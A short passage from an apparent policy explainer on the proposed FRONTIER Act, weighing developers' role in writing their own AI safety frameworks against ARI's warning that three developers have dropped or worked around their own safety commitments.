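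Developers know their models best, so Congress has good reason to consult them. ARI warns against letting them write the rules, and claims that all three have abandoned or worked around some of their own safety commitments in the past two years. Developers would still write their own frameworks under the FRONTIER Act, so much would depend on how strict the Under Secretary made the minimum requirements.
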